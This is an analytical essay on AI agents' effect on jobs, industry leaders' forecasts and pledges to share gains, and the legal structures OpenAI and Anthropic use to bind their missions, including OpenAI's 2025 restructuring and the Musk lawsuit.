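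Codex, OpenAI's agent, provides better evidence of a shift. OpenAI estimated that by May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A single such request was enough to count, and an AI model made the estimates. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that under 1% of individual users and 17.3% of users in organisations used Codex over a 28-day period. Yet Codex produced 63.3% of business users' output tokens. If those figures cover comparable groups and periods, the average business user of Codex generates about ten times as many tokens with it as the average business user does in ChatGPT. Tokens are not the same as completed work, as Virtualization Review (2026) cautions, but they are close to what OpenAI charges for. A small number of people who delegate heavily therefore already matter more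 to the business than a much larger number who ask for advice.

The most direct evidence about jobs comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), for which its economists interviewed people at 58 American companies that use Claude. They chose the companies for variety, so the results can't be generalized to the whole economy, and customers may not tell their supplier unflattering stories. According to a Chinese account, Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, nine had cut outsourced work such as software development and customer service, and two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs.

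The drop-in worker has proved less simple than Aschenbrenner expected. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the most valuable uses required companies to reorganise, for instance by giving one person a whole process to run or by moving staff to the reviewing and judgement that agents could not do. Anthropic has done much the same. As its agents took on more, the share of junior people among its new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. So far, agents have mostly replaced contractors and applicants who never got an offer, and neither group appears in customer stories about saved time.

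## How the companies answer for job losses, 2025–2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was then 4.2%, so even a rise to 10% would have put about ten million more people out of work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which published the interview, noted that he had just spent the day on stage promoting Claude's ability to write code.

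Amodei wanted AI companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. He described a future he thought quite possible, in which "cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year" and a fifth of people have no job. Other AI executives had told Axios that they were also worried, but not on the record.

### What other executives predicted

Altman accepts that many jobs will disappear but expects people to be glad of the change eventually. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "whole classes of jobs" would go, but that the world would become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. Hassabis told CNN the same month that he worried less about jobs than about people misusing AI, and that new technologies usually create better jobs.

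In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella distinguished knowledge work from knowledge workers. He argued that AI could automate much of what office staff do today and that the staff would move on to other tasks. Three months later Microsoft was cutting 6,000 jobs, many of them held by engineers. Musk, who expects the biggest change, predicted in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years, and he has said that everyone will receive a "universal high income".

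In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", Mark Zuckerberg presented Meta as an alternative to others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate "all valuable work" and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". Meta earns its money from advertising, so it has less need than OpenAI or Anthropic to sell employers a substitute for staff. But it is also an employer, and in January 2025 Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta would probably have AI capable of a mid-level engineer's work that year, and that this would eventually reduce the need for people to write code. The contrast in his letter therefore concerns what Meta sells and gives little indication of how many people it will employ.

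### Somebody would build it anyway

Amodei justifies building something he expects to eliminate so many jobs by arguing that nobody can "step in front of the train and stop it", but that a developer can help steer it. This assumes that if one company withheld its agents, a competitor would soon sell equally good ones and workers would be no better off. Anthropic (2026) similarly argues in its *Economic Policy Framework* that a company that slowed down on its own would only lose its customers to faster competitors.

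But a delay would help workers even if a competitor catches up. If the nearest rival is six months behind, and an agent would replace a million people who each earn $60,000 a year, withholding it for those six months would preserve $30 billion of wages. It would also give those people six months to look for other work. The defence weakens the further ahead a company is. This is awkward for Anthropic and OpenAI, because they need investors to believe that competitors can't easily match their models.

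Anthropic's best reply is that rules for everyone would achieve much more than one company's restraint. It says it would support regulations and incentives that manage how fast firms replace workers, provided they apply across the industry. This is consistent with the claim that no single company can stop the process.

Those rules could come too late. Anthropic would support them if disruption reached the level of its second scenario, about 10% unemployment, when some ten million more Americans would already be out of work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI changes completely. Anthropic recommends designing the response in advance, but a law that takes effect only when unemployment reaches 10% would have to pass well before then to be of much use.

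### The duty to warn

Dario Amodei also defends giving the warning. He believes developers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming" because they see what their models can do before the public does. When Anthropic recruited Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, described a "dual responsibility" to understand AI's economic effects and to act on them.

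A duty to warn people of a harm is not permission to cause it. Amodei acknowledged the contradiction and replied that workers are at least "a little bit better off" if they have been warned. That may be true of a student choosing a career, but it is less clearly true of someone whose employer hears the same warning. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reported that chief executives were cutting staff because AI leaders kept telling them that adequate replacements were imminent. In most cases the tools could not yet do the work, and some companies were already having to reverse their cuts.

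This is also why critics regard the warnings as advertising. A forecast that AI will soon do the work of junior lawyers frightens junior lawyers, but law firms can see in it a chance to save a lot of money. The forecast also supports Anthropic's estimate of a $30 trillion market. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Nolan that professional investors would probably treat that figure as a kind of mission statement, but small investors were more likely to take it at face value. A June commentary in Fortune (2026) described the competition to go public as "a race to sell a story" before the returns had appeared.

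When critics accuse him of hype, Amodei suggests that they ask themselves, "what if they're right?" He has a point, because a forecast can come true even if it helps the forecaster sell AI, though this doesn't settle what his motives are. Altman's and Nadella's more optimistic forecasts are also convenient for their companies, because many employers would rather buy a "coworker" that makes their staff more productive than a product whose maker predicts mass unemployment.

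One test that could help distinguish candour from marketing is whether a forecast is precise enough to be proved wrong. Amodei's range of one to five years runs until May 2030, and *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Amodei's emphasis has changed since he gave it. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that automating 90% of a job could make people ten times as productive at the rest. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. Honest uncertainty could explain these changes, but they make it hard to say what would prove him wrong.

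Publishing inconvenient evidence is a better sign. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment and that he did not expect it to cause one over the next year. A company interested only in advertising the power of its models would have had little reason to let him publish that. But Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and AI was becoming unpopular, so reassuring data were also useful to the company.

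The most convincing evidence would be a company's support for measures that cost it money. In the Axios interview, Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, adding, "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest." The proposal costs Anthropic nothing until a government enacts it. In his 2026 essay, Amodei promises "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals on testing models and job displacement. If Anthropic spends heavily on lobbying for a tax on itself, that will be much stronger evidence than the interview.

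### New jobs, or no need for them

Altman likes to imagine a lamplighter, someone who lit street lamps by hand, amazed by modern prosperity. Electric light ended that job, but people found others, and most became far richer. Predictions of permanent mass unemployment have a poor record, which is a good reason to doubt new ones.

The comparison assumes that displaced workers can find work the machines can't do. Electric light could not do other jobs, such as nursing or bookkeeping. If AI can learn a new occupation as quickly as a displaced worker can, the economy may create many new tasks without creating many new jobs. AI may also improve too quickly for people to retrain, even if suitable work exists.

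McCrory answers that current AI is "stubbornly jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. He found no occupation in the US Labor Department's database in which Claude handles every task. He also found that people who know more about a subject get better results from Claude and recover better from its mistakes. This is good evidence that today's models still need people, but each new model can change that.

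Amodei's remark about automating 90% of a job depends on the Jevons paradox, in which total use of something rises because it has become cheaper to use. Suppose AI does 90% of an accountant's work, so each accountant can serve ten times as many clients. If the price falls by 90% and customers buy ten times as much accounting, every accountant keeps a job. If they buy only four times as much, the profession needs only 40% of its staff. Demand for software might well grow tenfold, but demand for tax returns probably won't, because most people need only one a year.

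Anthropic says it tries to help customers find new sources of revenue instead of only cutting costs, and the companies its economists interviewed reported increased output more often than savings. But Anthropic can't increase demand for what its customers sell.

Musk's prediction does not depend on new jobs being created. If machines produce nearly everything, people could live well without working, as long as someone arranges for them to receive a share of the output. Hassabis, who has spoken of "radical abundance", told the Guardian in 2025 that distributing it fairly was a political question.

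### Evidence on employment

The best-known evidence that AI is already causing job losses is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published in August 2025. They used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They also compared workers within the same firm to control for anything that affected the whole company at once.

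Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022. Employment of software developers in that age group fell nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks, and there was little sign of a decline where it tends to assist people. The researchers based this distinction partly on Anthropic's data on how people use Claude.

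Sceptics point out that the decline began when ChatGPT was new and few companies had reorganised work around it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm removes much of the effect of these factors but not all of it, since a technology company that overhired may stop recruiting junior programmers before it makes other cuts.

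Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found a similar pattern in 2025 using different data, the work histories of about 62 million people at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as adopting AI if it had advertised jobs for people to integrate it. Junior employment at those firms fell relative to others, mainly because they hired fewer junior workers, while senior employment continued to grow.

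Other studies found almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects larger than 1% on either two years after ChatGPT's release. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. But the data ended in 2024, before companies could buy agents that completed whole assignments. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the US economy was changing only slightly faster than during the early years of the internet.

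In a more recent analysis, McCrory found that unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, the same as when Amodei gave his warning, and had not risen faster for people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. But he also found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed occupations.

These findings can all be true, because the young people most affected are a small part of the labour force. If there were 3 million of them, for example, a 13% fall in their employment would mean 390,000 fewer jobs. Even if all of those people were looking for work, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to the national unemployment rate. Some would study for longer or take jobs outside the exposed occupations, so the increase would be smaller. The evidence so far gives some support to Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs but none to his forecast about unemployment.

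Layoff counts are less informative. The Miami Herald reported data from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that employers cited AI in nearly 55,000 US job cuts in 2025. That is under 5% of the roughly 1.2 million cuts the firm counted. Employers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better than admitting to weak sales. Layoff counts also leave out vacancies that companies never advertise.

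In its policy framework, Anthropic recommends that governments also watch labour's share of national income. Automation would reduce that share, but so would a rise in profits for other reasons, and the share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT.

### Three scenarios and Moll's objections

In September 2026 Anthropic published an economic model with three scenarios for the end of the decade. Nolan (2026) summarises the model in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. In the mildest scenario, AI assists workers and has about as much effect as the internet. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, though businesses don't yet use it for all of that work. Economic growth doubles, knowledge workers' wages stagnate and everyone else's rise.

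In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work better than people and creates almost no new jobs. The economy grows by 15% a year, enough to double in about five years, and unemployment rises well above the level of an ordinary recession. Anthropic does not say which scenario is most likely. Users can enter their own assumptions about how fast AI improves, how quickly companies adopt it and how often it replaces people.

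The model calculates growth from what the economy can produce and does not account for whether people can afford to buy it. This omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where many consumers have lost their wages. Anthropic acknowledges the omission and calls the model a "stark simplification of a complex reality". The model also leaves out government policy, financial crises and catastrophic risks.

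Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and his colleague Alex Imas doubt that growth could reach double digits within a decade. They calculated that becoming ten times richer in 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year, which would make the world a hundred times richer in 30. Moll argues that five conditions would all have to hold:

- Automation spreads through the economy much faster than it ever has before.
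- People keep spending on the things that AI makes cheap.
- There is enough total demand to buy the extra output.
- No major cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI begins to improve itself through automated research.

If the five conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of meeting all of them would be about 3%. They probably aren't independent, because AI that improved itself could also be easier to adopt, so the true figure could be much higher. Even without exact probabilities, Moll's argument shows that rapid progress in AI research alone isn't enough.

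Moll thinks people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own work to the whole economy. He compares them to German industrialists in 2022, who knew how badly their factories needed Russian gas and wrongly concluded that the economy could not cope without it. Programmers have adopted AI agents very quickly, but Ramp, which tracks business spending on AI, found that the share of businesses paying for it rose only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Nolan that apart from coding agents, the developers had not yet built anything that made most office workers meaningfully more productive.

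Slower growth would reassure workers worried about their jobs only if AI also replaced fewer of them. The "so-so" automation that worried Acemoglu and Restrepo eliminates jobs but adds little to the economy. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told NPR that fast growth could produce enough tax revenue to help displaced workers in ways "unimaginable today". If Moll is right about growth and Amodei is right about jobs, AI will displace workers without producing that revenue.

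### Offers to share the gains

Companies and their founders have offered some of their own money, but most of their proposals would need government action. The table compares the offers with the $30 trillion a year Anthropic was preparing to present to investors as its market. The table assumes Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, the valuation Fortune reported in August 2026.

| Offer | Who controls the money | How binding it is | Size | Share of one year's $30 trillion market |
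|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Needs stockholders' approval; increases are at the board's discretion | 5% of shares, or $100 billion | 0.3% |
| Anthropic founders' giving pledges | The seven founders | A public promise | 80% of their wealth, or about $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund | Anthropic | A company commitment | $200 million | 0.0007% |
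| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The foundation's board | The foundation owns the shares | About 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, then worth $130 billion | 0.4% |
| Token tax | Government | Not binding until it becomes law | 3% of AI revenue | Up to 3% |
| OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund | Government | Not binding until it becomes law | Not specified | Unknown |

The comparison is harsh in one respect, because nobody expects Anthropic to capture the whole market. The $100 billion is about half the annual sales that Nolan reported the company hopes to reach by the end of the decade, which is nearly $200 billion. But the shares are a one-time gift, while lost wages recur every year. If the fund spent 5% of its value each year, it could give about $290 to each of the 17 million Americans who would be out of work at 10% unemployment.

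Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to charities or pay money directly to "specific populations", such as workers affected by AI. The company promises not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, which makes it more flexible than a charity but leaves Anthropic in control. Displaced workers have no say in Anthropic comparable to that of its trustees or founders. Most of its directors will answer to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders.

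The fund can grow by 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline were $2 trillion, the fund would start with 5% of the company, or $100 billion, and after the first increase could have 7% of a $3 trillion company, or $210 billion. This is a sensible way to insure the public, because the fund grows most if AI makes Anthropic very rich, which is when workers may need the money most. It also gives people who care about the fund another reason to want Anthropic to grow quickly.

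ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about 20% of Anthropic's shares will go to the public good, including employees' donations that the company matches. Most of that probably comes from the seven founders, who have promised to give away 80% of their stakes but can choose any cause. Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?* estimated that each founder would own almost $20 billion of a company worth nearly $1 trillion, so the promised shares would be about 11% of the company. Anthropic announced its fund shortly before its stock-market listing and, as Rao (2026) observed in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, amid increasingly negative public reactions to AI, which was good timing for publicity but doesn't reduce the value of the shares.

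Anthropic's $200 million research fund will pay for trials and evaluations of public policies (Fortune, 2026). The fund equals about one day of the company's third-quarter revenue. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic started Claude Corps, which pays fellows to work at nonprofits and will give at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Claude. The grants total at least $4 million, and the free use will introduce the organisations to Anthropic's product.

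OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns a much larger stake in OpenAI than Anthropic's fund owns in Anthropic, though new fundraising dilutes that stake. The foundation's first large commitment, of $25 billion, was for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI's risks, neither of which replaces the salaries of people who lose their jobs.

OpenAI has mostly offered workers training and policy ideas. In September 2025 it promised to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030 and announced a platform to match them with employers. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which it published in April 2026, proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, trials of a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, and a shift in taxation from labour toward capital. The tax proposal addresses a real problem, because the US government depends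 heavily on taxes on wages and would lose revenue if machines did more of the work.

Anthropic's framework is more detailed. At around 5% unemployment, it recommends wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, training grants, and tax credits for companies that retrain workers instead of dismissing them. At 10%, it adds longer unemployment benefits and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out. Taxpayers would fund most of this, and the tax credits would go to companies that adopt AI, many of which would be Anthropic's customers. For larger and permanent job losses, Amodei supports measures such as universal basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains.

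A 3% token tax would not go far toward a basic income. Giving $1,000 a month to 17 million unemployed people would cost about $204 billion a year. To raise that much, AI companies would have to sell $6.8 trillion of AI a year, 34 times Anthropic's target for the end of the decade. Even if they captured the entire $30 trillion market, the tax would bring in $900 billion a year, less than the trillions of dollars Axios suggested it could eventually raise. Brookings lists token taxes alongside public wealth funds and changes to tax rules that encourage automation, and a serious programme would probably need several of these.

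Anthropic proposes giving all working-age Americans investment accounts, beginning with those most at risk from AI. Of the company's proposals, this one has the strongest case for starting now. The federal government already provides such accounts for newborns. *Policy on the AI Exponential* says these can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants them to hold shares in AI developers as well. The company admits that the accounts would do little for someone who loses a job soon. At 7% a year, $5,000 becomes about $7,000 in five years, the outer limit of Amodei's original forecast, and nearly $20,000 in twenty.

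There is also a political reason not to wait. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people "having leverage through creating economic value". Like Brynjolfsson, he worried that people could lose this leverage, which would make it harder for them to demand a share of the gains. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national sovereign wealth fund in June 2026. Under such a fund, elected officials would decide how to distribute the money, and a company could not withdraw its contribution if its directors or priorities changed.

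## OpenAI's conversion and the legal structures meant to protect a mission, 2025–2026

Directors leave and priorities change, so a company that wants people to trust its mission for decades has to bind its future leaders to that mission. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to do this through their legal structures. Each is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and each has given a second body power over its board: a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

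### What a public benefit corporation has to do

The rules in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* require directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. The rules don't assign weights to these interests, so the directors decide how much profit an improvement in safety is worth.

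A company might have a finished model that would earn $3 billion over the next three months, while its safety staff want those months for more tests. The directors could delay the release because a serious failure would hurt the public and, eventually, the company, or go ahead because customers would benefit and the revenue would pay for safety research. A court would probably uphold either decision. Directors have done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not in itself count as a conflict, so a director with a billion dollars in shares can vote for the release.

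The balancing duty therefore mostly permits directors to give up profit for safety and protects them from investors who object. That protection has some value, but courts already give the directors of ordinary companies wide discretion, and a competent lawyer could defend most safety delays as good for long-term profits. Public benefit status probably matters more in a sale. An ordinary Delaware company that has decided to sell control generally has to seek the best price, whereas a public benefit corporation can choose a more careful buyer who offers less.

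Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only $2 million of stock when that is less than 2%. OpenAI is not listed, so at a valuation of $1.25 trillion plaintiffs would need $25 billion of its shares. At Anthropic, which is listed, $2 million is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. Going public therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic for neglecting its mission. An investor who thinks the company too cautious can sue just as easily, and both would face the same lenient standard.

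A public benefit corporation must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on its objectives, its measures of progress and how well it has done. The board chooses the objectives and measures, and the company need not publish the report unless its own rules require it. An AI developer's board could therefore choose the number of people using its free chatbot as a measure, and the company could truthfully report great progress.

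Delaware also makes it easy for a company to give up public benefit corporation status. Until 2020 this required the votes of two-thirds of its shares, but now board approval and a simple majority vote are enough, unless the company's certificate of incorporation requires more. To protect its mission from determined investors, a company therefore needs more than the statute.

### OpenAI tries to end the nonprofit's control

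In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed turning the capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would give up control and receive shares, using the money to fund work in health, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had foreseen, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. A rich charity might also do more good than one that controlled a company too poor to compete. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could cut the round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

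In the open letter Not For Private Gain, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop the plan. They argued that the nonprofit's control was itself the safeguard OpenAI had promised the public, so no number of shares could make up for losing it. Meta had also written to California's attorney general to oppose the conversion, though it had an obvious interest in slowing a competitor.

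The nonprofit's control had already failed as a safeguard once, when the board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back. That weakened the opponents' case, but it was a reason to strengthen the nonprofit, whereas OpenAI's board was proposing to give up control that it held on the public's behalf.

The attorneys general had unusual authority over the conversion. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

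OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, received about 26% of the new OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation controls the company through special shares, regardless of the size of its stake. These shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written consent to change the mission, sell most of the business or give other new shares voting rights over directors.

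OpenAI's much larger funding round of March 2026 went ahead with the nonprofit still in control, so investors evidently had not needed it to give up its power. But they may well have needed ordinary shares, which they received.

The end of the profit caps changed what the nonprofit can expect to earn. To take an invented figure, the investors' capped claims might have totalled $300 billion. If OpenAI eventually returned $1 trillion to its owners, the nonprofit would have collected $700 billion under the caps, compared with $260 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI returned only $200 billion, the nonprofit would have collected nothing under the caps and would now get $52 billion. The break-even point is about $405 billion. These figures leave out dilution by later investors and the Foundation's right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Still, the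 nonprofit earns more under the new terms if OpenAI does moderately well, and far less if OpenAI succeeds in building the AI it says it is building.

Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. A future OpenAI board in a dispute with Microsoft could at least seek computing from other suppliers.

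### The terms on safety

OpenAI accepted conditions from both states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the fuller version, and these are the main terms on safety:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
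- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and see everything its directors see.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control.

The rule that directors consider only the mission is much stricter than Delaware's balancing duty. In the example of the model that would earn $3 billion, OpenAI's directors could not consider the $3 billion at all. But the rule applies only if somebody decides that the question is one of safety. The mission of benefiting all of humanity is also broad enough for directors to justify considering the money, using any of OpenAI's usual arguments for releasing and selling its models.

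The committee's power to halt a release is more useful because the committee can use it without persuading the company's board. But the committee's independence is limited. The terms required only two of the nonprofit's directors, Kolter and one other, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this. The others can serve on both boards, so they may have to overrule a decision they made as company directors. Each year they must take training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on keeping the two sets of duties separate.

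The nonprofit can also give its control away. California's terms guarantee that control only while the nonprofit holds its special shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to part with them. This board is the successor to the one that proposed giving up control in 2024. The attorney general gets three weeks' notice to prepare an objection but cannot veto the decision.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it is hard to name a successful one.

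### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a donor who had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce OpenAI's original promises. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He first sued in March 2024 and refiled the case in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

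Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after about two hours, nine jurors found that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He may struggle because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026).

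The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity. The outcome therefore neither clears the company nor supports Musk's statement that its leaders stole one, though people on both sides have read more into it.

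Time limits make lawsuits a poor way to protect a mission that changes gradually, because a donor who sues at the first step has little proof that the mission is in danger, and may miss the deadline by waiting for more. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI argued for a three-year limit on the claim that it had breached a charitable trust and a two-year limit on the claim of unjust enrichment. For a suit filed in 2024, the three-year limit reaches back only to 2021, by which time OpenAI had already created its capped-profit arm, taken Microsoft's money and begun selling GPT-3.

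### xAI and DeepMind

Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the same legal form. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, between Musk's first and second lawsuits against OpenAI over its promises. xAI did not announce the change, and it had no foundation or trust that needed to consent. The change probably made little difference to xAI's conduct, since the status had required so little, but it shows that the status offers little protection when the founder who chose it changes his mind.

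When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a promise of an ethics board. They later spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing.

Google already owned DeepMind and was paying for its losses, so the founders had little to bargain with except a threat to leave. An independent DeepMind could have refused the 2023 merger with Google Brain, although it might still have needed Google's computers and might have agreed to the merger anyway.

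### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic designed its protections before it needed public investors. Directors normally answer to stockholders, who elect and can remove them, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. The company therefore gave a special class of stock, Class T, to a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust had the right in 2023 to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. It can now elect four of the seven directors.

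For its stock-market listing, Anthropic added a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which together carry the remaining 49.9%. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the general vote elects only three directors, so the founders' majority does not give them control of the board.

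*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, in The Information, cites people familiar with the plan as saying that its purpose was to insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. This protects safety decisions that the founders want to make. If they hold back a model and the share price falls, investors can complain or sell, but they cannot vote the founders out. The Class F share also lets the founders give away most of their stakes, as they have pledged, without losing control.

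Anthropic's Class F share protects the founders' judgement, whether or not that judgement favours safety. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through extra votes, which are not generally seen as a safety measure. Nearly half of the technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of Anthropic's founders cannot agree on a vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A holders. A serious disagreement among the founders about safety could therefore hand the general vote to investors, even though the share was meant to protect the founders from them.

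The Trust is the more original part. Its trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat was empty at the time of the filing. Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and none of the four made a career in AI safety research. They can take expert advice, but they may be slow to challenge managers who know the models much better than they do.

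### Who would win an argument over delaying a model

Anthropic's trustees could not order Dario Amodei to hold back a profitable model for six months if he wanted to release it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing denies them authority over strategy and daily management. The trustees would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, who must use their own judgement and whose balancing duty would let them decide either way. If all four favoured the delay, they could outvote the other three directors and instruct Amodei to wait, or replace him.

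If one of the four sided with Amodei, the Trust could remove that director and elect another. The founders could not prevent this at a stockholders' meeting, because the Class F share carries no vote on the Trust's directors. On paper, determined trustees would eventually prevail, but finding a new director can take months, and the company could release a finished model before then because a release can be done in a day.

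Anthropic's Trust has been slow to fill a vacant board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, a director elected by the Trust, resigned in May 2026 and had not been replaced by early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. So for at least four months, Amodei and the two other stockholder-elected directors could have prevailed even if every director elected by the Trust had opposed them. According to Zinner, one of the Trust's four seats needs an additional approval, so a dispute over that seat could leave it empty again.

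Mowshowitz reads the filing as also letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Anthropic issues Class E shares to its employees, excluding the founders, and states on the cover page that holders vote "only on certain limited matters". It does not list those matters there, and Popular AI describes them as "specified protections". Either description could include a power to overrule the Trust, but neither confirms that it exists.

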